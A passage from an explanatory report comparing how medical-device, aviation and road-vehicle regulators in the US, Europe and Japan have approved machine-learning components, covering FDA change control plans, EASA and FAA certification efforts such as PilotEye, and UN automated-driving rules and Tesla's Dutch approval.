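The 2019 paper is milestone 1, the regulator's first document devoted to learned components. An earlier candidate is the FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, drafted in 2009 and finalised in 2012. Most of the software it covered was trained on data, but the guidance defines its subject by what the software does, so it would also cover a hand-written detector. Counting this guidance would move the first document ten years earlier and the first final guidance twelve years earlier.

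The FDA issued its first final guidance, milestone 5, in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) dates it to 4 December and describes it as largely consistent with the draft. RAPS (2024), which gives 3 December, notes that the FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general. The guidance addresses a gap that remained in 2019, when the agency had a working way to approve a frozen model but no way to let the model change afterwards.

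The life-cycle guidance is much broader. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers development, risk, user interfaces and submission contents. The FDA later placed the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance. The agency's log of new documents, *CDRH New* (FDA, 2026), shows no final version between late May and 24 September 2026. The FDA's most general statement of what it expects from an AI device was therefore still a draft after more than 1,600 authorisations.

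Standards also came late. The clearest candidate for milestone 4, the first agreed industry standard, is BS/AAMI 34971, which British and American standards bodies published in 2023. It explains how to apply the existing risk-management standard for medical devices to machine learning.

### How a change control plan works

A company normally has to apply again if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pump or a scanner, but retraining can improve a machine-learning component several times a year. If every retraining needed a submission, companies would tend to leave old versions in use.

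Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a change, and the test that the changed version must pass, before the company makes the change. Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The software works with two makes of X-ray machine, and the company expects to add a third and to reduce false alarms.

1. In its original application, the company describes those two changes specifically. A general promise to improve the software would not do.
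2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol says what new images the company will collect, how it will keep test images separate from training images, how it will retrain, what scores the new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the other, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
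4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the authorisation covers both.
5. A year later the company retrains the network and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company records the results, updates the labelling and releases it without a new submission.
6. If the version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants something outside the plan, such as detecting pneumonia, it has to apply again.

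In this example, the model is still frozen whenever a doctor uses it. The FDA has approved a series of frozen models in advance, each of which must pass the same tests. It lets the company run those tests, so the quality of the protocol matters more than any single test result. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that such plans are available for all three routes to market.

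The FDA also accepted change control plans before it issued guidance on them. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses take heart ultrasound images, with such a plan attached. That was three years before the draft guidance and nearly five before the final one. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Take-up is still modest. IntuitionLabs puts the share of new AI clearances with an authorised plan at 10.2% in 2025.

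### Generative and foundation models

As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the kind that composes text or images. A government spokesperson confirmed this to MedTech Dive. But IntuitionLabs lists a 2026 clearance for triage software from Aidoc that is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The software flags urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, and the FDA can check a flag against the right answer just as it checked PAPNET's choice of cells. The model's size and generality make little difference to that check if the output is narrow.

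A device that drafts radiology reports has no such short list of possible outputs. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is concerned the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Counting right and wrong answers on a representative sample, the method that made special policy unnecessary in 1995, becomes much harder. This time the agency has published a paper before approving the first such device.

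The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 for discussion only, as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes a "competency-based assessment", modelled on the way doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice. Developers of foundation models could file confidential information with the FDA, so that a device maker could build on a model without knowing its internals. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

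Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed risk scale that rises with the software's independence, from giving information to acting fully autonomously. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the 26 questions in the FDA's discussion paper extend to agentic AI. The FDA received more than 500 comments.

A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by doing administrative work, because no company wants to go first. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added generative wellness advice in 2024 and said it needed no submission. A few firms have approached the FDA instead. The agency has given several generative tools, including two that draft chest X-ray reports, "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers. It has also admitted some generative products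 to a pilot programme in which companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation, including one that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice.

No generative device has been approved yet, so we know only how long the wait has lasted so far, which is very short if counted from the August 2026 paper. The wait has two causes, and the dates don't show how much each contributes. The FDA has not said what evidence would be enough, and few companies have been willing to find out by applying.

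### Europe

In the European Union, a device that passes its notified body's assessment receives a CE mark. Europe has had no public list like the FDA's, so nobody can identify its first approvals as confidently. Muehlematter and colleagues (2021) found 240 AI devices with a CE mark and 222 authorised by the FDA between 2015 and early 2020. Of the 124 devices they could match across both markets, 80 reached the European market first.

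One reason was that the older European rules let manufacturers certify much low-risk software themselves. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021 and required a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. Loganathan and colleagues report fewer approvals in Europe than in the United States in recent years, and link this to the region's more demanding approach, which now includes the EU AI Act.

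Approval preceded guidance in Europe as well. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal, without review by a radiologist. European authorities did not publish their first joint guidance on how medical-device law applies to AI systems until June 2025. ChestLink sorts images much as AutoPap sorted smears in 1998, screening out the clearly normal ones and leaving the rest to people.

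## Avionics: many drafts and few approvals

EASA published its first document on machine learning in February 2020, but as of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved a learned component for a civil aircraft. The FDA, by contrast, approved learned components for more than 23 years before it published anything devoted to them.

The table lists the two agencies' main steps side by side. It includes the two best-documented products: PilotEye, a camera system that looks for other aircraft, and a program from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude.

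| Date | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2020 | First roadmap; first study with Daedalean | |
| December 2021 | First concept paper | Receives the PilotEye application |
| April 2022 | Certification review item for PilotEye | Issue paper for PilotEye |
| 2022 | | Research report with Daedalean on landing guidance |
| May 2023 | Second roadmap | |
| March 2024 | Second concept paper | |
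| July 2024 | | First roadmap |
| By September 2025 | | Agrees a method for the Collins altitude adviser |
| November 2025 | First proposed rule | |
| June 2026 | Third concept paper, as a proposal | |

### Europe wrote guidance first

EASA's roadmap of February 2020 is milestone 1 for aviation, the regulator's first document devoted to learned components. EASA and Daedalean, a company that hoped to apply for approval, then worked out together what to ask of applicants. They published a 104-page study of design assurance for neural networks in March 2020, and their second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, produced the report on the camera-based aircraft detector. The studies introduced "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns from data. According to Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, an undated page on the company's plans, the studies partly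 led to EASA's first concept paper.

A regulator that develops requirements with a future applicant may end up with requirements that suit that applicant. Daedalean knew the requirements earlier than its competitors did, but it still did not get a certificate quickly.

EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the concept paper of December 2021, ran to 174 pages. The second issue, in March 2024, ran to 283. Both sort applications by how much the human does, on a scale that EASA (2026) summarised in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities:

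- Level 0 automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 acts on its own under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

These AI levels are easy to confuse with design assurance levels A to E, which grade how bad a failure would be. A traffic detector that advises a pilot can be Level 1 AI at design assurance level C.

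EASA proposed the third issue on 3 June 2026, extending the guidance to Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and said it expected this to be the last concept paper under its current roadmap. Applicants still had no final guidance more than four years after the first concept paper.

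The first proposed rule is *NPA 2025-07*, a "notice of proposed amendment" that EASA published on 10 November 2025. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in every sector, and EASA wrote the proposal in response to those requirements, so its timing had more to do with the Act than with whether any product was ready. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them.

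Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, so adopting the first would not complete the rules an aircraft maker needs. Europe's wait for milestone 5, the first final rule or guidance, has lasted at least six years and nine months and is censored because it has not ended.

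Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA handles early projects through special conditions and certification review items based on the concept papers, so that applicants need not wait for the rule. They report that several manufacturers and equipment suppliers had applied by September 2025, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA had written in its second roadmap, in May 2023, that its first two concept papers "paved the way" for approving AI systems that support end users. Yet its September 2026 conference paper lists roadmaps, concept papers, a proposed rule and research, but no approved product. EASA was describing its progress to other regulators, so it would have had good reason to mention one.

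### The United States took applications first

The FAA began examining machine learning in about 2021 or 2022. A subcommittee of its outside advisers asked for a roadmap in spring 2022 and later had to repeat the request. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) reproduces their complaint that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because they did not know how to get it certified. The advisers called other regulators' roadmaps, presumably including EASA's, "vague, ambiguous, and not useful" to industry.

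Pham, the agency's chief scientific adviser on the subject, proposed to work from the bottom up, starting with specific applications and then generalising. He ended with slides headed "History of SECOND", which paired the European roadmap with the Diamond Rio music player and the American one with Apple's iPod, apparently to suggest that the later entrant can do better. He expected the FAA's roadmap to come out by October 2023, but the agency did not sign it until 23 July 2024.

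In the roadmap, the FAA argues that AI and its uses vary too much for anyone to know in advance what evidence each use will need. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models. It says companies should propose projects, preferably of low criticality, and settle the evidence for each one in an issue paper. The FAA can work case by case because many aviation rules let applicants show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator". In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, calls that phrase a skeleton key.

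The roadmap also sets out a sequence of more general documents:

- By the end of 2024, a draft policy statement would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a draft memo would list points for them to discuss with the agency.
- In early 2026, one or more "certification position papers" would generalise from several issue papers about the same kind of use.
- Advisory circulars, the usual form for a means of compliance, would follow at a date "TBD".

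It is unclear whether the first two drafts appeared on time, so the planned dates may not be the actual ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing about nine months after the deadline, rely only on the roadmap and the issue papers to describe the FAA's position. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but it omits drafts whose comment period has ended.

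July 2024 is the better date for milestone 1 in the United States, though 2022 is a possible alternative. In 2022 the FAA published a 140-page report on a research project with Daedalean, which included flight tests of a neural network that guides light aircraft to a runway. One aim was to find out whether the learning-assurance process could satisfy the FAA's intentions for future policy. The report is entirely about a learned component, but it describes one experiment and does not set out how the agency plans to regulate.

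Issue papers have drawn criticism for reasons unrelated to AI. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Its sponsors are concerned with electric air taxis, whose certification has taken years. A project that combines a new kind of aircraft with a learned component would need issue papers for both.

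### A joint standard that keeps moving

American and European regulators normally avoid writing separate technical rules by recognising the same industry standard, as both did with DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, founded in 2019, is responsible for the equivalent standard for machine learning, which is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

The committee's first document, a statement of concerns about existing standards, was due within six months, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee. It was not finished until 30 April 2021. The first SAE ballot on the standard itself closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, nearly eight times as many as EASA received on its guidance for multi-core processors. EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation on 1 August, and a second SAE ballot was due in March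 2026. These dates come from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides the committee presented to an FAA meeting.

The target publication date has moved at least twice. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's page gave 31 December 2025. The committee's slides in August gave June 2026. By 27 October 2026, the page gave 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft. Three supporting reports, including one on worked examples, had a target of June 2027.

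EUROCAE's page seems to use the last day of a year as a placeholder. It dates the statement of concerns to 31 December 2020 and a later glossary of AI terms to 31 December 2024, while the committee's own slides give 30 April 2021 and 12 December 2024. The date "31 December 2026" therefore probably means that EUROCAE hopes to publish some time in 2026. But the June 2026 target did pass without a publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, which came out that month, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development.

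About seven years after the committee began, aviation has therefore still not met Milestone 4, the first agreed industry standard that an applicant could follow. Even if the industry agreed on a standard, each regulator would still have to recognise it as a means of compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both have reservations.

EASA worries mainly about timing, because it wants to use the standard in the rules that the AI Act requires. It also insists that the standard keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft, and that it reflect experience from real certification projects.

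The FAA has a more fundamental objection. It thinks the draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It would rather see requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and evidence that the finished system meets them. Pham drew the same contrast in 2023. His diagram of EASA's approach shows questions about every stage from requirements to code, while his diagram of the FAA's approach divides the same chain into a developer's side and a regulator's side.

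This disagreement could continue after the standard is published. If the FAA recognised the standard only with additions, an applicant would have to satisfy the European process and also produce the American measurements. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that such duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to certify. The AIA, a US aerospace industry body, wants each regulator to accept the others' findings and warns that moving too quickly would fragment the rules. It does not mention that if regulators move only together, they must all wait for the slowest.

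### PilotEye: five years without a certificate

Avidyne, an American avionics maker, and the Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye, a product for light aircraft that uses Daedalean's detector. One camera faces forward and one faces each side, and a neural network searches their images for gliders, birds, parachutes and aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The system warns the pilot and supplements existing traffic equipment, so its approval would meet milestone 2.

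Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model, and arranged for EASA to assess it at the same time. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne is responsible for most of the hardware, and Daedalean for the algorithms, the software and one specialised chip. They are seeking approval at level C.

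Both regulators responded within months. In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item, which suggests that finding a procedure was not the difficulty. The expected date then slipped repeatedly:

- In July 2022, AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) quoted Avidyne's president as aiming for 2023. Daedalean's own plan gave the same year, with an upgrade to level B for emergency automatic landing in 2024.
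- Two Aviation Week articles, evidently from 2024, gave later dates. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year or early in 2025, and Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025.
- At the Paris air show in June 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company was aiming for the end of that year.

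Regulators examine aircraft software in four audits, known as stages of involvement, which cover the plans, the development work, the test evidence and the finished product, in that order. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article in a pilots' association magazine, reports that PilotEye had passed the first two and that the third was to begin in summer 2025, more than three years after the application. That schedule was good reason in mid-2025 to doubt that PilotEye would be certified by December. The article adds that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

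Neither company appears to have announced a certificate since. PilotEye still appears to be uncertified about five years after application, and it is nearly a year past its last public target. PAPNET, the cervical-smear reader, went from application to approval in less than 14 months.

The regulators account for only some of that time. Avidyne's president said in 2022 that both agencies were giving good support. Daedalean had to fly over different regions of Europe and the United States to collect training and test images, and it had to document the source of every piece of data. Gouverneur says the two agencies are watching each other's progress to stay aligned, which may help later applicants more than this one. No public record shows how much of the five years went to the companies' work and how much to the agencies' reviews.

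The company's incentives may also have changed. Destinus (2026), a European maker of unmanned aircraft, announced on 5 January 2026 that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said that civil aviation work would continue and that the purchase would speed up defence work. Gouverneur had already described sales to military and unmanned-aircraft customers as a way to prove the products without a civil certificate. A company with such customers can wait for PilotEye, or put its engineers on something else.

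### Collins: an agreed method, not yet an approved product

Collins Aerospace chose a much easier case. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can already do this, but it needs a lot of computation, so Collins trained a compact neural network to replace it. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety. At the conference panel that Evans reported on, Collins engineer Kyle Ford said the company offered no new capability and wanted "to test the certification path itself".

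Collins began the process with a white paper that described the network and its operating domain, the data and the training procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then negotiated what evidence would satisfy the regulations. According to Ford, Collins worked with the agency for more than a year. The result was an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which records the agreed means of compliance. It was in place by September 2025, when Bezzecchi and colleagues described it. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.

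That paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Collins, or another company with a similar agreement, would still have to build equipment containing the network, produce the agreed evidence and obtain an authorisation for it. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues mention such an authorisation. Ford said that the work "proved it could be done", which is true of the negotiation, but the case is still open for milestone 2.

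The agreement is a fairly easy case, even as a precedent for a method. Level D requires no structural coverage, so that objection to neural networks does not apply. Collins also has a conventional algorithm that gives the right answer for any combination of inputs, and can check the network's output against it as often as it likes. Nobody has such an algorithm for interpreting a picture of the sky. The FAA's roadmap lists three common uses of AI in aviation: solving known equations efficiently, recognizing features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings. The altitude adviser is an example of the first, and PilotEye falls somewhere in the other two.

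### Did the order make a difference?

The two regulators' approaches differ less than the labels suggest. EASA wrote its guidance with a future applicant and opened a certification review item for PilotEye in the same month that the FAA opened an issue paper. The FAA has been supporting the joint standard while working through individual projects. A company applying in 2022 would have faced much the same process with either regulator, except that EASA had lengthy guidance it could read beforehand.

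The main argument for writing guidance early is that a company can see what evidence it will need before it spends money on collecting it, and every applicant sees the same text. The risk is that a regulator without products to examine will ask for something that nobody knows how to provide. In its concept papers, EASA asks applicants for numerical limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The agency has since supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet this and other objectives.

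By starting with applications, regulators can keep the evidence they require in proportion to a real product, and the Collins project shows that a company and a regulator can agree before any standard exists. But issue papers are usually confidential, so the next applicant may learn only that an agreement was possible. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. American medical-device law handles this better because it lets later applicants build on the first device of its kind. The FAA's planned position papers could give aviation applicants some of the same help.

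Neither approach has clearly produced better results. Europe published its first roadmap more than four years before the United States did and has a proposed rule. The United States has an agreed method for one low-criticality function. No difference in approved products has appeared yet, but this is weak evidence that neither approach is much faster, because there are so few known applications.

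### What stays excluded

No current plan covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's AI programme manager, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, says the agency will not initially accept applications with a learned component at level A or B. This holds even if the network is a small part of a larger system, because the component must meet its assigned level in full. The first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than level C, and the committee has not agreed on what to require above that. Daedalean's plan for a level B landing system in 2024 went beyond anything the regulators had offered.

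The only official estimate for the higher levels is in the FAA's roadmap, which states that harmonised methods for highly critical frozen models "might be possible in three to five years", given focused research and cooperation. Counted from July 2024, that is mid-2027 to mid-2029. The estimate is for methods, so approved products would come later still.

Models that learn in service are further from approval. The FAA gives them a lower priority, expects them to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, and thinks they may need new regulations. ED-324 excludes them. A company can train a model by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, in a simulator and then freeze it, so EASA's new material on the method does not by itself bring learning in service closer to approval. Reinforcement learning is also on the committee's list for the second issue of ED-324.

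Manufacturers have adapted to these limits by limiting their use of machine learning. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi company, told the same panel as Ford that Joby's autonomy system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods for everything else.

Small drones may offer a way around the exclusions. The FAA accepts more risk for them than for airliners, and its roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. A learned component could then control a drone under the same assurance level that covers an altitude suggestion in an airliner. If milestone 3, the first approval of an output that no person checks, is reached first on a drone, the assurance level alone will be weak evidence of how soon airliners will follow.

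### Earlier flights and an arguable exception

Aviation's wait is much longer when measured from the first demonstration instead of the first document. NASA flew neural-network flight controls on a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, in the 2000s. In one series of flights, the engineers simulated the failure of a stabilator, a movable tail surface, and the network adjusted the controls to compensate. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites the NASA report on those flights.

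NASA's flights would be an unfair starting point for measuring the delay, which would then be about twenty years without an approval. The network adapted during flight, which regulators still don't allow, and NASA was flying a research aircraft, not seeking a civil certificate. The flight tests in the FAA's 2022 report with Daedalean are a more suitable starting point for frozen models that interpret images, although others may have flown similar systems earlier.

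Aviation also arguably accepted machine learning years ago. The FAA's 2024 roadmap describes ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems, as using risk models "developed through machine learning", although Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* the same year that commercial aircraft contained no AI components at all. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, so an error could be far more serious than a poor choice of cruising altitude.

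The claim depends on what counts as learning. The designers of ACAS X built a probabilistic model of how aircraft encounters unfold, had a computer score each possible action in each situation, and stored the results in a table. The computer solved a stated problem rather than inferring rules from examples, and an engineer can look up any entry and recalculate it. ACAS X therefore does not count under a strict definition of a learned component. Researchers have since trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in much less memory, and such a network would count if a regulator approved it.

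## Road vehicles: the whole vehicle is approved, or nothing is approved in advance

Cars that rely on neural networks already carry paying passengers without a driver, so road transport is far ahead of aviation in use. It is harder to say when regulators accepted the technology, because approval works differently across countries. Under type approval in Europe and Japan, the authority normally needs a rule to approve against, so the time to acceptance can be measured from the rule to the first approval. Under American self-certification, there is no federal approval, and no federal standard covers how well software drives. The time to acceptance there can only be measured to a state permit, a first driverless service, or the day a regulator steps in after a crash.

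Both systems use SAE International's levels of driving automation, which are unrelated to the levels used in aviation. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in stated conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operating domain.

### A rule for traffic jams

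The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29, writes the technical rules that Europe, Japan and many other countries apply. It adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, on 24 June 2020. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and now has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The original text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, covered only highways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Driving Vision News describes the regulation as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 driving, and reports that a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

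Regulation 157 contains numbers that an inspector can test. Suppose a slower car cuts in front of the automated one, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, as the other car enters the lane, is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the brakes to respond. For a speed difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. An inspector can stage this on a track and measure the result without knowing whether a neural network or handwritten code recognised the other car.

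Honda received approval before the regulation took effect. Japan had amended its Road Vehicle Act to cover Level 3 equipment from 1 April 2020, and Honda (2020) announced on 11 November that the transport ministry had approved its Traffic Jam Pilot. The Japanese standards required the equipment to work only in its approved conditions, warn the driver before those conditions ended, and stop the car safely if the driver did not respond. The car went on sale in March 2021, according to Honda's *Automated Drive*, though Honda leased only 100 of them.

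Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, granted the first approval under Regulation 157 to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system in December 2021. This was about 17 months after WP.29 adopted the regulation and 10 months after it took effect. These intervals are short, but they don't include the years spent drafting the regulation.

### What the 2026 rules demand

On 24 June 2026, six years to the day after it adopted Regulation 157, WP.29 adopted two instruments on fully automated driving. There are two because the member countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets parallel requirements under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to bring them into its own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving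 cars* notes that neither covers driver-assistance systems.

The law firm Sidley describes the main requirements in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which it based on the January 2026 draft:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must have processes for managing safety from development until after the sale, and must submit them to regular internal and external audits.
- **Safety case.** It must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within a stated operating domain.
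- **Testing.** It must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. The authority can demand demonstrations or more tests.
- **Monitoring in service.** It must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns.
- **Data recording.** Each vehicle must store data on how the system performed.

*UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) quotes the draft's overall standard, which is to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. One provision reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft has no equivalent of Regulation 157's formula for a car cutting in.

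The change probably follows from the wider operating domain. A committee can list the main ways another car might interfere in a motorway traffic jam and write a test for each, but it cannot do that for every street in a city. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This makes the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case more important. Guidance meant to help assessors in different countries reach consistent judgements is still a draft, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

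Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, so no authority can have approved a vehicle under it yet. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Regulation 157 followed the same timetable, with a notice on 22 July 2020 and entry into force exactly six months later. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave too early a date when it reported in June that the rules should enter into force in roughly one month.

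The European Union already had its own regulation for approving fully automated vehicles, adopted in August 2022 and at first limited to small series. A 2026 amendment adds requirements for automated valet parking.

The 2026 rules will also keep changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked to prepare at least two more rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

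### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands* reported that this was the system's first approval in Europe. The name is misleading because the system is Level 2 and the driver remains responsible throughout.

Tesla used two legal routes together, according to Electrek (2026). UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake under a driver's control. For functions that did not fit the existing rules, Tesla relied on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which lets one country approve a new technology if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is valid only in that country until the EU decides, but other countries may recognise it in the meantime.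 RDW notes that Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

RDW says it examined the system for more than 18 months, so the work must have begun by about October 2024, soon after Regulation 171 took effect. The application date isn't public. RDW normally doesn't comment on applications, but it made an exception because Tesla kept announcing when it expected approval.

RDW outlined its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, after questions in the Dutch parliament in June. It had spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, with more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It had also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with the system had driven in Europe against data from recent Teslas without it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report monthly instead of annually.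 RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

That goes well beyond reviewing documents, but outsiders cannot check it because RDW keeps the manufacturer's commercially sensitive information confidential. RDW also changed its conclusion slightly, from "safer" than other driver-assistance systems in April to "at least as safe" in June. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that the functions appeared to go beyond even the next planned amendments to Regulation 171.

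Other countries recognised the Dutch approval one at a time. In November, Italy became the twelfth European country to allow the system (Herger 2026, *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD*). France and Germany, among others, pressed for changes. Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and reduced how far the car could exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved the changes (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW gives the system's new name as Tesla Assisted Driving.

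EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, so the April approval is still provisional.

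The system does not fit milestone 2, the first approval in an advisory role, very well. The driver must check the output, but the steering takes effect immediately, and the driver may have less than a second to correct a mistake. By contrast, a technician using PAPNET could study the 128 pictures for as long as necessary.

### The United States: exemptions and state permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal vehicle standards. Sidley explains that the law requires these standards to be specific and objective. Such standards can be written for brakes and seat belts, but nobody has an objective test for good driving in general. An American standard modelled on the 2026 UN rules would therefore be hard to reconcile with the law. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations. A bill introduced in February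 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

Existing federal standards can still obstruct automated vehicles, because many assume a human driver. NHTSA examined 81 of the standards in a research project on how they could apply to unconventional designs. A company that wants to sell a vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel needs an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020, to the delivery company Nuro. It excused Nuro's small driverless van from the requirements for mirrors, a conventional windscreen and a particular kind of rear-view camera.

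Nuro's exemption is therefore poor evidence that the regulator accepted its driving software. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, needed no exemption for its early services because it fitted its equipment to ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals. The need for federal permission depends on whether a vehicle lacks required equipment, such as mirrors, and not on whether a neural network drives it.

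The states decided who could use the roads. In May 2013 NHTSA advised them to allow self-driving cars only for testing, but the advice was not binding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
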